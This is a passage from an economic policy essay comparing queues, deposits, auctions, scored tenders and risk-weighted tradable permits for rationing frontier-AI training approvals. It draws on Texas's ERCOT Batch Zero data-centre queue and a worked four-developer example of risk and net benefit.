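3. ERCOT would sort the projects. "Base load" projects keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. "Studied load" projects share what is left, and may get all they asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. The rest are excluded and have to wait for another batch.
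4. A single study would give each project an amount of power for every year from 2028 to 2032.
5. In the second quarter of 2027, developers would have to commit by posting security and proving that they control their sites.
6. ERCOT would then redo the plan for the committed projects only, and publish the power lines to be built that autumn.

Suppose a developer asks for 500 megawatts (MW) in 2028, but the grid can reliably supply only 100 MW until a new line opens in 2030. KSAT reports that ERCOT would offer a partial allocation of 100 MW at first and the full 500 MW once the line was ready. Developers can also connect sooner or receive a larger allocation if they build their own power plants or let ERCOT cut their supply when local lines are full.

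On 3 August, four days before the sorting was due, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in the queue. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving new connections for large data centres. The state's Public Utility Commission later let ERCOT issue provisional results, which reached the utilities on 3 September.

| Category | Projects | Power requested (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 |
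| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 |

National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that Batch Zero removed about 61% of the requested power before the new study began. It also gives Vegas's preliminary count from July, in which 315 projects had no qualifying study and another 47 had not submitted a computer model. Some of those were probably real projects that had started late, so the 61% doesn't measure how much of the requested power was speculative.

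The remaining applicants still want 194 GW, more than twice the record demand, so the harder part of the rationing is yet to come. About a third of that is base load, which keeps its allocation from the old first-come, first-served system. Batch Zero therefore ends that system only for the other two-thirds.

Each result is also conditional. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) says a project can still be disqualified if it fails verification or does not correct its model. ERCOT originally planned to check documents for a sample of projects while the study ran, but the governor's order requires it to finish checking before the study starts. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT sent questions to 231 large users, asking for evidence such as a lease or deed and permits.

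ERCOT must report by 10 December which projects remain eligible, and the commission will discuss the findings a week later. As of late November there was no public sign that the pause on connections had ended. ERCOT says it will miss its April 2027 date for the study and cannot yet give a new one, according to Utility Dive. The delay may grow further, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

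ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) says that the late sorting will also delay its long-term demand forecast, and with it an assessment of the grid's reliability. Companies that met the July deadlines have gained little from doing so. If politicians can stop a process at any moment, applicants have less reason to prepare carefully for its deadlines and more reason to get whatever approval they can now.

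The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees most US electricity transmission outside Texas. In 2023 it told grid operators to study new power plants in groups and to demand deposits and proof of control over the site. In June 2026 it issued orders on large users such as data centres, and the grid operators replied in November.

### Requiring the work before the filing

The basic repair is a readiness test, which requires applicants to do certain work before they join the queue. In Texas this work includes the engineering study and the computer model. For a training approval, it could include a finished safety case, a security inspection and a plan for testing the AI model during the training run.

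In the four-developer example, C and A still win if officials accept applications only after full preparation, but their combined risk falls from 11 points to 4 and the net benefit rises from $5 billion to $12 billion. Officials can apply this test by checking that the preparation is done, without measuring anyone's risk.

That is easier but remains difficult. Developers still race under this rule, but to finish the required work, and they will hurry most over the parts that reviewers cannot see. A reviewer can confirm that a developer tested for dangerous abilities, but it is much harder to tell whether its staff tried seriously to bring those abilities out or stopped at the first reassuring result.

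Suppose reviewers can see only half of full preparation, and the hidden half accounts for half of the extra months and half of the reduction in risk. If every developer files as soon as the visible half is done, C files after 3.5 months with 4 risk points, and A after 4.5 months with 3.5. B and D are ready at 6.5 months. C and A win again, and both files look complete, but the net benefit is $8.5 billion instead of $12 billion.

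Applicants may also fake or buy the visible part of the work. A company can pay for an option on land it never plans to use, and a consultant can sell the same safety case to several developers with the names changed. ERCOT tries to prevent this by asking for documents that cost money to produce, such as construction contracts and purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times. Company representatives must also swear to many of their answers, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*. Sworn statements make lying riskier but do little about real but poor work.

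When a readiness test isn't working, nearly every applicant passes it but many winners later drop out. In Texas, the useful measure is how many of the 362 provisionally accepted projects remain after the commitment deadline. For training approvals, officials should compare each developer's forecast of its model's abilities with the abilities measured at its checkpoints. If early filers are wrong more often than late ones, the queue is probably rewarding careless forecasts. Officials could also examine a few randomly chosen applications in depth, which would at least make it risky for applicants to neglect the work that officials can't easily see.

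### Deposits

A deposit discourages people from applying just in case. Batch Zero requires studied projects to post $50,000 per megawatt, so a 1,000 MW request needs $50 million. That is a large sum for a speculator with an option on a field, but a minor expense for a company planning an AI data centre of that size, which costs tens of billions of dollars.

The right size depends on how likely the applicant is to use what it wins. Say that a slot is worth V to a developer that uses it, that the chance of its wanting to do so is p, and that it loses a deposit of D if it wins a slot and leaves it unused. Ignoring the cost of the application, it will apply if

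pV > (1 − p)D.

For a slot worth $6 billion, like C's, a deposit of about $61 million would deter an applicant with a 1% chance of using the slot. Deterring an applicant with a 10% chance would take about $670 million, and one with a 50% chance, $6 billion. Deposits therefore work well against speculators but poorly against undecided frontier developers, who are more likely to be the problem in a queue for training approvals.

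Large deposits, even refundable ones, favour rich companies. At 5% interest, tying up $670 million for a year costs about $34 million, which OpenAI or Google would barely notice and a start-up might not be able to raise.

A more serious objection to deposits for AI is that they discourage developers from stopping dangerous runs. Suppose a developer wins a slot and then discovers that its planned run is more dangerous than it thought. Officials want it to stop, but stopping would cost it the deposit. If an accident would cost the developer $50 billion, then without a deposit it would give up a $6 billion run once the risk of an accident passed 12%. With a $670 million deposit at stake, it would continue until the risk passed 13.3%.

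Officials should therefore return the deposit to a developer that withdraws for safety reasons, provided it gives them the evidence. Some developers will invent a safety problem to get their money back, but the evidence requirement makes this harder, and a real finding could help other developers. The signs of trouble would be a series of vague safety withdrawals, or a deposit that drives out small applicants while large ones still leave slots unused.

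### Batch windows

A batch window, which the FDA uses in a one-day form for generic drugs, removes the reward for filing just ahead of a rival and lets officials compare applications side by side. The window's length strongly affects the net benefit. If, as before, each developer's risk falls steadily between bare and full preparation, a window that closes after five months would let all four developers apply, but A would still have 3.2 risk points and D, with only bare preparation, would have 3. If those two won, the net benefit would be $10.8 billion. A window of eight months gives A, C and D time to prepare fully, but the result still depends on which of them officials choose. Choosing A and D would give $14 billion, the best possible result, while choosing C and D would give only $10 billion.

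Texas closed its first window 22 days after approving the rules, although ERCOT had been discussing the batch since January. A company with no engineering study could hardly produce one in that time. The short notice limited the rush but also favoured companies whose projects were already well advanced.

Companies have a reason to ask for too much in an application window, at least where officials can grant part of a request. A company that expects to get 60% of what it asks for can request 167 MW when it needs 100. If everyone does this, total requests rise by two-thirds, each company gets a smaller fraction of its request, and the next round of requests is even bigger. Requiring financial security for every megawatt requested helps, because the padding then costs money too. Allocating whole training slots avoids the problem, but a cap measured in computing operations would not, because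 officials could grant part of a request.

Officials should watch for requests that grow from one batch to the next and for winners who accept a partial allocation more readily than expected. Requests for exceptions are another warning sign. ERCOT received more of them than it was willing to take to the commission, which suggests that deadlines were too tight, rules were too hard to follow, or applicants thought an exception was worth asking for. A long gap before the next application window is also dangerous, because a developer that expects to wait a year after missing a deadline will rush to meet it. ERCOT planned to start accepting applications for its next batch in the summer of 2027.

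### Limits per applicant

In the four-developer example, a plain queue would let C file two applications after one month and take both slots. C might have a use for both, or might only want to keep A out. A limit of one slot per developer prevents this.

Texas evidently lets one company hold several places in the queue. Galaxy, a data-centre builder, has five projects in Batch Zero with a combined 4.2 GW, including three at one campus. There is no sign that these are speculative, and ERCOT had approved two of them before the batch began. For power lines, it usually makes more sense to limit demand by location than by owner, because each line can carry only so much.

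Training slots are different because there may be only a handful, and each one a developer fails to get benefits a rival. A developer could get around a limit by applying through a subsidiary, a partner or a start-up it has funded, so officials would need to count companies together if they share owners, chips or key staff. This is difficult in AI because Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and also develop their own models. A strict rule would treat separate developers as one, while a loose rule would let a single developer apply through several companies.

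If new companies with no products appear shortly before a window opens, that would suggest the limit is failing, especially if they plan to use the same data centre. A limit can also do harm when it works, because giving two slots to the safest developer may be better than giving one each to the safest and the most careless.

### Milestones and losing a place

The remaining repair, the milestone, applies after the allocation. The winner must do something specific by a set date to keep its place. The main milestone in Batch Zero is the commitment deadline, which ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026) describes as a way to turn allocated power into firm demand that a project can borrow against. Projects that miss the deadline drop out before ERCOT decides which lines to build.

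Texas may add to this through a standard contract, which the commission's staff published for comment in November. The draft would let ERCOT give a customer's capacity to someone else in certain circumstances. It would also set a minimum bill based on the peak demand in the contract, so a company that reserved 1,000 MW and used 200 MW would pay for more than it used. National Law Review reports that the staff have asked whether to forbid companies from transferring their contracts, a ban that would make it harder to reserve power just to resell it.

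A minimum bill has an advantage over a deadline because the company pays for each month it holds unused capacity. The company therefore has a reason to give up the capacity as soon as its plans change, and officials do not have to decide whether it is making progress. The equivalent for a training slot would be a monthly fee from approval until the run starts.

Deadlines and monthly fees can both bring back the haste they are meant to cure. Suppose officials approve A at month two, after minimal preparation, and cancel its slot if it has not started training within three months. A would start at month five with 3.2 risk points, although waiting until month seven would have reduced them to 2. A monthly fee also pushes A to start early, but less strongly. A developer that starts training just to keep its slot may cause the accident the scheme exists to prevent, whereas a token start in a power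 queue wastes some construction materials at worst.

Milestones for training approvals should therefore cover preparation rather than the run itself. A developer might have to show by one date that it has secured its data centre, and by another that outside testers have the access they need. It would lose its place if it failed to do the safety work, but not if it needed more time to deal with a problem it had found. Officials would have to grant extensions for such problems, and some developers would exaggerate problems to keep slots they were not ready to use. Officials could let the next developer in line go first and keep a place for the delayed one in a later window. This would reduce the harm to developers with real problems and make exaggeration less useful.

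If many runs begin in the last days before a deadline, the deadline is probably determining when developers start them. A run that stops soon after it starts, or uses far less compute than the application described, may have been a token start. Repeated extensions for the same developers suggest hoarding or favouritism.

Outsiders can spot these patterns only if officials publish the dates and outcomes, and companies are unlikely to volunteer them. KEDT reports that when ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 data-centre projects for permission to publish their answers about energy and water, the developers of only six had said they were willing by 3 December. A government should make publication a condition of applying, because it will have little leverage once it has handed out the slots. It should exempt details that would help a thief or a rival.

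## Selling permits to the highest bidder

A price auction compares all bids at one closing date, so nobody gains a slot by filing before a rival. However, it gives developers no credit for exceeding the minimum safety standard.

### How an auction would run

Officials have to decide whether bidders do their safety work before or after the auction. If they admit only developers that have finished it, the losers may have spent months preparing for a run they cannot start. Alternatively, they could sell the right to a slot and let each winner begin training once it passes review. This wastes less effort, and a winner can take its time because no other developer can take its place, but some winners will fail the review.

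In a sealed auction, each developer submits one secret bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until the number of remaining bidders equals the number of permits. Winners may each pay their own bid (pay-as-bid) or all pay the same price, usually the highest losing bid (uniform pricing).

Suppose each of the four developers bids the full value of a slot. A bids $10 billion, B $9 billion, D $7 billion and C $6 billion. Under a uniform price, A and B win and each pays D's bid of $7 billion. An ascending auction gives the same result, because C drops out at $6 billion and D at $7 billion, leaving two developers for two slots.

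In a uniform-price auction, a developer that wants only one slot does best to bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If B bid $8 billion instead of $9 billion, it would still pay $7 billion when it won, but it would lose a profitable slot if D bid $8.5 billion. In a pay-as-bid auction, A and B would try to guess D's bid and offer slightly more. If either guessed wrong, D or even C could win a slot.

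Honest bidding is no longer the best strategy when a developer wants several slots. Suppose a second slot is worth $9.5 billion to A. If A bids honestly for both, it wins them at B's losing bid of $9 billion each and gains $1.5 billion in total. If it bids for only one, the price falls to $7 billion and A gains $3 billion. A limit of one slot per bidder removes this incentive and prevents one company from buying every slot.

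Ascending auctions let bidders learn from each other, which helps when nobody is sure what a permit is worth, but they also let bidders signal to each other. In a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of radio spectrum, the phone company Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz for five blocks and 20 million for the other five. New bids had to be at least 10% higher, which would raise 18.18 million to about 20 million. Its rival T-Mobil took this as an offer to split the blocks equally, bid 20 million for the cheaper five, and the auction ended. Frontier AI has few developers, who know each other well, so sealed bids look safer for training slots. Officials would also need a minimum price, because with only two qualified bidders for two slots, there would be no losing bid to set the price.

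A cap on compute would need a different auction, because developers would want different amounts, at different times and on different chips. Private companies are starting to design markets that handle this. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes one planned by the exchange company OneChronos and Auctionomics, the auction economist Paul Milgrom's firm. It would let a buyer bid for an uninterrupted block of time on new chips, or offer slightly less for more hours on older ones, and would then find the best combination of all the bids. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* calls it the first financial market for this kind of computing power. High prices in such a market bring in more supply, which they would not do under a cap.

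### What happens to care

When A and B win, their slots are worth $19 billion. The net benefit is $12 billion if both prepare fully and $6 billion if both do the bare minimum. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the $5 billion from a plain queue.

After the sale, A and B each have to weigh safety against delay. Suppose an accident would cost each of them $50 billion, as in the two-developer example. Full preparation takes five months longer and reduces either developer's risk by three percentage points, which is worth $1.5 billion to it. Each will prepare fully if a month's delay costs it less than $0.3 billion. That is a fairly low limit for a run worth $9 billion or $10 billion, especially if A and B are racing to release a product to customers, since the auction ends only their race for slots.

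The bids so far ignore the developers' own losses from an accident. A sensible developer would subtract its expected loss from its bid, which changes who wins. These are the bids, in billions of dollars, if everyone plans to prepare fully:

| Developer's loss from an accident ($bn) | A | B | C | D | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | A and B |
| 50 | 9 | 6.5 | 5 | 6.5 | A, and B or D |
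| 100 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | A and D |

If developers had to pay the full $100 billion in damages, the auction would choose A and D, the best pair, and officials would not have to measure anyone's risk. Full liability does less for a queue, where developers still hurry to beat each other. Liability and auctions therefore work well together in theory, but few developers could pay $100 billion, and their bids reflect their own estimates of the risk, which may be far off.

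### Plan A's permit sales

The most detailed proposal for selling permits is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A. The group published this scenario covering the next fourteen years in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Industry that relies on AI must locate in special economic zones that inspectors monitor, and the production of robots and chips can grow no more than fourfold a year. Governments sell permits for that production to the highest bidders, who may trade them freely.

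In 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. A robot permit costs about $200,000. Most of the fees go to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 per adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults outside the US and China get an average of $1,200 a year at first.

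The figures for 2032 are roughly consistent. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. But $12 trillion is more than a third of the American economy's current annual output, so the dividend depends on extraordinary growth. It would also have to replace most people's wages, since only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

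Unlike training approvals, Plan A's permits let a company build capacity, and regulators separately ban research they consider too dangerous. The auction is meant to divide a limited total and raise money. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find it equivalent to funding a basic income with a tax on chips and robots. Ownership would remain concentrated. They expect the permits to be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies have to buy them before they build anything.

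Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that the plan would have officials cap compute and create "state-administered scarcity rents". Krier also doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032 and that permit revenue could support such large payments. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it has explained its growth forecast at length and that Krier does not engage with the explanation. One of the plan's authors adds in the comments that cap-and-trade seems the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate.

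Auctioning permits involves central planning of a kind, since officials decide how many exist, but it also uses a market, since the permits go to the highest bidders. Any binding cap creates scarcity rents, which are the profits from holding something others cannot have. Companies would keep those profits if the permits were free, whereas an auction collects at least part of them for the public.

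If most voters depend on the dividend from permit fees, a government that needs to tighten the cap for safety may reduce everyone's income by doing so. If a tighter cap instead raised permit prices enough to increase total fees, the government might keep it tight when safety no longer required it. It would be wiser to have a safety regulator set the cap without regard to revenue.

A more serious criticism is that the cap is too loose. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would still grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the extra compute if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed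 in 2040. Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly, since it is easier to add chips later than to destroy them.

The AI Futures Project knew about this danger and proposes that the United States and China each keep their data centres where the other country can destroy them if the owner cheats. It also expects extra compute to let developers build large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of smaller ones that are harder to understand. Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage but doubts that either country would destroy so much of both economies. An auction would not settle this dispute, because it only distributes whatever total the governments choose.

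An auction also doesn't settle how countries agree on the total. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to allow, other than bargaining and threats between presidents. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had deliberately left this open and would welcome a better idea. It must also be clear what the cap covers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if consumer chip output seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A might have to extend cap-and-trade to those chips or require a redesign that makes them useless for training AI.

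### The bidder that sees the least danger

An auction favours developers that underrate their own risk. Suppose a slot is worth $10 billion to a developer and an accident would cost it $50 billion. If the developer believes the risk is 5%, it will bid up to $7.5 billion. If it believes the risk is 1%, it will bid up to $9.5 billion. Increasing liability to $100 billion widens the gap, with bids of up to $5 billion and $9 billion. The change that made the auction choose the safest developers therefore also gives a larger advantage to those that underrate their risk.

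Honest mistakes are enough to cause this. Suppose four developers value one slot equally and each has a true risk of 5%, but each is equally likely to estimate its risk at 2%, 5% or 8%. A developer that estimates 2% then wins about 80% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four makes that estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers first described it in 1971, to explain why oil companies tended to win drilling rights where they had overestimated the oil.

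Experienced bidders allow for the winner's curse by lowering their bids. This protects them from overpaying, but if everyone does it, the most optimistic developer still wins. A winner that considers why the others bid less than it did might at least prepare more carefully.

Queues also favour optimists, because a developer that sees little danger in minimal preparation is more willing to file early. The problem is therefore a reason to have officials, rather than developers, judge whether each bidder meets the safety floor, not a reason to prefer a queue. If the floor is weak, an auction will probably select for overconfidence, and changing the bidding format will not fix that.

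### Rich bidders and excluded rivals

A developer may also bid for a slot just to stop a rival from using it. In the four-developer example, A pays $7 billion when it buys one slot. To take both, it has to outbid B, which raises the price to $9 billion per slot and A's total payment to $18 billion. Buying the second slot and leaving it unused therefore costs A an extra $11 billion, which is worthwhile only if being the sole company with a new model would bring in more than that. If A left the slot unused, the net benefit would fall from $12 billion to $8 billion, assuming full preparation.

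The high cost of buying out a rival gives some protection against exclusion, and limiting each company to one slot gives more. But even with a limit, a company's bid for its own slot may include the profit it expects from shutting someone else out. Officials can't tell how much of a bid reflects useful work and how much reflects customers the company hopes to keep away from rivals. Exclusion is easier to hide with compute permits, because a company that buys more than it needs can call the surplus a reserve.

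The richest companies may win even without such a motive. If B were a start-up that could raise only $6.5 billion, it would lose to D, although B's slot is worth more. Defenders of auctions answer that investors will lend to any company whose project is worth more than the permit costs. This argument is less convincing for AI than for most industries, because outside investors have trouble judging an unbuilt model, while Google and Amazon can pay from their own profits.

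American spectrum auctions have given small companies discounts, which bigger companies then tried to exploit. In 2015 two small bidders claimed about $3.3 billion in discounts, although DISH, a large satellite television company, had supplied most of their money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused the discounts because it found that DISH controlled both bidders. If AI start-ups got similar discounts, officials would have to find out who funds each one. Officials would need the same investigation to enforce a limit on how much any group of related companies can buy, but a limit offers no discount to companies that set up a front.

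### Does an expensive permit cause haste?

Critics of auctions fear that a company that has paid $7 billion for a slot will skip safety work to start earning the money back sooner. The standard reply is that the price is a sunk cost. The developer has paid it whether the run starts in March or August, so it should make the same choice as if the slot had been free. In the earlier calculation, A compares the $1.5 billion it gains from full preparation with what it loses from five months of delay, and neither amount includes the price of the slot.

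Experience with mobile phones broadly supports this reply. The first American mobile companies got their licences free in the 1980s, while those that entered in the mid-1990s paid for theirs at auction. The newcomers did not charge more to recover the cost, and prices fell as competition increased. High fees don't seem to have made companies rush, either. Germany sold six licences for third-generation (3G) networks for about €50 billion in 2000, and two of the winners never launched their own networks. Sweden gave out its 3G licences almost free the same year, but its companies still missed their deadline for building networks.

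These cases provide little evidence about safety, because a phone company that builds its network quickly does not put the public at risk. They also don't rule out two ways that the price of a permit could affect how careful an AI developer is.

One is bankruptcy. Suppose the $50 billion that A would lose in an accident is everything the company owns. Paying $7 billion for a slot leaves it with $43 billion to lose, so full preparation is worth only 3% of $43 billion, or $1.29 billion, instead of $1.5 billion. Borrowing the $7 billion affects the shareholders in much the same way, because the lenders would share the loss. Debt can be worse if the loan falls due before the model earns anything, because the owners could then lose their company by delaying for safety.

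Debt can badly distort an auction. In 1996 NextWave bid about $4.7 billion for 63 American mobile licences under a scheme that let small companies pay 10% first and the rest over ten years. Licence values fell, and NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC tried to take the licences back, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2003, and the airwaves went unused for most of that time. The instalment plan had encouraged high bids because companies would profit if values rose and could default if they fell. A developer that bought a training slot this way could also leave the government with the loss, so officials should ask for full payment at the time of sale.

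The other is expiry. If permits last only six months, A has to start training with 2.6 risk points instead of 2, and B with 6.8 instead of 5, assuming as before that risk falls steadily during preparation. The net benefit drops from $12 billion to $9.6 billion. This would happen even if the permits were free, because a developer that misses the deadline loses the whole value of its run. Officials should therefore worry more about how long permits last than about their price. In the example, nine months is long enough for both winners to prepare fully.

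### When dearer compute makes a race safer

An auction of compute permits raises the cost of every extra chip, unlike an auction of slots, where developers pay one lump sum. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how the price of compute affects developers in a race. Each developer buys some compute and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Its performance is

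p = B X_p^β,

and the odds that it avoids a disaster are

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive a developer's safety and performance work are, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with compute. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts every developer.

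More expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, this threshold is 1. When θ is 2, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.71, so cheap compute makes the race more dangerous. When θ is 0.5, doubling both multiplies the odds by 1.19, and an expensive permit would reduce safety because developers would cut back on safety work as well as performance.

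Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that results on safety tests improve with compute, but this evidence doesn't show how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. The case for making compute expensive therefore depends on an unknown number. Exempting safety work from the permit requirement would avoid part of the problem, if officials could tell which work qualified.

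Jensen and colleagues also consider charging developers different prices. A large enough discount for one developer can push the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. This partly answers the fear that rich companies will take everything, though the result depends on a fixed prize for winning and leaves out the danger of so much power in one company. A small discount can increase the risk, because the other developer may neglect safety to keep up.

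That makes it hard to help careful developers. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far harder than the other does, the discount should go to that developer. An auction tends to give more compute to the optimist instead. But when the two disagree only moderately, or when the loser can cause a disaster too, helping the more worried developer can reduce overall safety. If they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one, because the more worried one will sacrifice less safety to compete.

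Jensen and colleagues tested these results on many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. Their model also assumes that developers choose only once and cannot leave the race, although one of an auction's main effects is to drive some of them out.

### Resale and hoarding

Plan A would let companies trade their permits, as many pollution schemes do. Permit trading is uncommon outside environmental law, though *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) lists a few exceptions, including taxi licences, liquor licences and airport landing slots. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes trading, but to make AI more efficient and easier for universities and small companies to develop, rather than safer.

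One safety benefit of resale is that it gives developers a reason to abandon dangerous runs. Suppose a developer holds a slot worth $10 billion, would lose $50 billion in an accident, and discovers a problem with its planned run. If it can't sell the slot, it will go ahead unless the risk of an accident exceeds 20%. If it can sell for $7 billion, it will give up the run once the risk passes 6%. Resale thus avoids the problem with deposits, which give a developer a reason to continue.

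The buyer has to meet the safety floor too, and it needs time to prepare. A permit with one month left would go to whichever developer was willing to start training within a month, so officials should reset the deadline when a permit is resold. They should also make the seller report any safety problem that led to the sale, because the same problem may affect the buyer's plans and a seller hoping for a good price has a reason to keep quiet about it.

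A company may hoard permits it does not need because it expects the price to rise or wants to keep them from a rival. Permits that expire quickly discourage hoarding but push companies to rush. A limit on how many permits each company can hold is safer, as long as it covers permits bought after the auction and counts related companies as one. A public register of permit holders would help officials enforce the limit. Frequent sales of a few permits at a time also make hoarding less profitable, because rivals can wait for the next sale.

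Permit holders also have an interest in keeping permits scarce. New York taxi licences sold for more than $1 million in 2014, then lost most of their value when Uber and similar companies began carrying passengers without them. Developers that had paid billions for training slots would presumably fight any decision to issue more, even if safety research had made a larger cap reasonable. Single-run permits limit this problem because their holders have less to protect after the run is over.

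Trading can also undo an award that officials made for safety reasons. Suppose they gave the two slots to A and D, the best pair. B could offer D $8 billion for a slot that is worth $7 billion to D and $9 billion to B, and each would gain $1 billion. With full preparation, the net benefit would fall from $14 billion to $12 billion. A government that awards slots for safety must therefore forbid resale or judge the buyer by the same standard it used to choose the seller.

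## Tenders and permits that reward safety

Unlike a price auction, a scored tender gives developers a reason to exceed the minimum safety standard, because safety counts towards winning. The government publishes a scoring formula, each developer offers a payment and a level of safety, and the highest scores win the slots. The main difficulty is that officials must put a number on each developer's safety instead of just passing or failing it.

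### How the formula works

Governments often buy goods this way when quality matters as well as price. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, worked out how suppliers respond to a formula that combines the two. With training slots the government is the seller, so a higher payment improves a bid:

score = payment − w × risk points.

The weight, w, is the extra amount in billions of dollars that a developer must pay to make up for one more risk point.

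Suppose a developer needs a score of s to win a slot worth V. If its run carries r risk points, it has to pay s + wr. Getting the risk down to r also costs it c(r) in delay and extra work, so winning leaves it with

V − s − [c(r) + wr].

The developer does best by choosing the r that minimizes the bracket. The bracket does not contain s, so the best choice is the same whether the developer's rivals are strong or weak. Competition therefore raises the payment but does not affect safety, which is the opposite of what happens in a queue. If w equals the harm that a risk point does to everyone else, the bracket is also the full cost to society, and the developer will take as much care as society would want.

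In the four-developer example, full preparation takes A five more months and removes three risk points. If w is 1, full preparation lets A pay $3 billion less for the same score, so A will prepare fully unless each month of delay costs it more than $0.6 billion. That limit was $0.3 billion in the price auction, where A's only reason to take care was the $50 billion it would lose in an accident. If A faces that loss in a tender too, w should be 0.5, because A already bears half of the $100 billion damage.

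The suppliers in Che's model differ in only one way, but AI developers differ both in how much they value a slot and in how quickly they can make a run safe. Asker and Cantillon (2010) extend the theory to suppliers that differ in several ways. The formula above still works fairly well in this case, because winning depends only on the best score each developer can reach.

It depends on a dollar counting the same in every bid. Many tenders give, for example, 60 points for quality and 40 for price, and award the price points by comparing each bid with the best one. The dollar value of a risk point then depends on what rivals bid, so developers must guess how much safety to offer. A scoring formula in dollars avoids this guesswork.

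### The four developers in a tender

With w at 1, a developer's best possible score is the value of its slot minus its risk points after full preparation.

| Developer | Value ($bn) | Risk points | Best score | Payment if it wins ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 4 | – |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 | – |

A and D win. The payments in the table assume what Che calls a second-score auction, in which a winner only has to match the best losing score, which is 4 here. A matches it by paying $6 billion with 2 risk points, and D by paying $5 billion with 1. As with a uniform price, a developer that wants one slot has no reason to understate what the slot is worth to it, so the tender picks the best pair, with a net benefit of $14 billion.

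Che also considers requiring the winner to match the best losing offer exactly, in both quality and price. That would be a mistake here, because if the losing offer were B's, A would be allowed to run with 5 risk points.

The winners depend on the weight. Below 0.5, B's higher value outweighs its higher risk, and A and B win, as they would in a price auction. Above 0.5, A and D win. Above 5, even A's best score is negative, so a government that rejected bids with negative scores would leave a slot empty even though A's run adds $8 billion more in value than in risk.

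A government that wants money has a reason to set the weight too low. Che shows that a self-interested buyer will reward quality less than it values it, to make suppliers compete harder on price. In the example, at a weight just above 0.5, A and D still win, but B's best score is now about 6.5, and they pay about $14.5 billion in total to match it, instead of $11 billion. The extra $3.5 billion only moves from developers to the public. But A's reward for preparing fully also falls by half, so it will prepare less than fully once a month's delay costs it more than $0.3 billion. The safety regulator, not the finance ministry, should therefore set the weight.

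### Permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes tradable compute permits that reward safety. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, which would set how many permits it needs for each unit of compute.

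Suppose two developers each plan a run of 100 units, and a permit costs $20 million. The careful developer has a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits and pays $1.6 billion. The careless one has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150 and pays $3 billion. It could save $1.4 billion on permits by becoming as safe as its rival.

The multiplier also stops resale from undoing the reward for safety, because the buyer's multiplier applies to the permits after a sale. If the careful developer sold its 80 permits to the careless one, they would cover only 53 units of compute, instead of the 100 they cover for the careful developer.

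One weakness is that the reward for safety rises and falls with the price of permits. At $5 million each, the same improvement would save the careless developer only $350 million. Christoph points out that the European Union issued too many permits at first in its carbon market, and prices crashed. In a market for compute, a crash would remove much of the incentive to be careful just when developers could afford more training. A minimum permit price would help preserve that incentive.

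Safety multipliers also mean that the government no longer controls the total amount of compute. Three hundred permits cover 375 units for developers with multipliers of 0.8, but only 200 for developers with multipliers of 1.5. That is sensible if the ratings are right. But if evaluators become more generous and the typical multiplier drifts from 1 to 0.8, the same permits allow 25% more compute even though no developer has become safer.

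Christoph compares the scheme to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and argues that bank regulators already handle the same trade-offs. But they have not always handled them well. Before the 2008 crisis, they let banks hold little capital against mortgage securities with top credit ratings, and many of those securities then failed.

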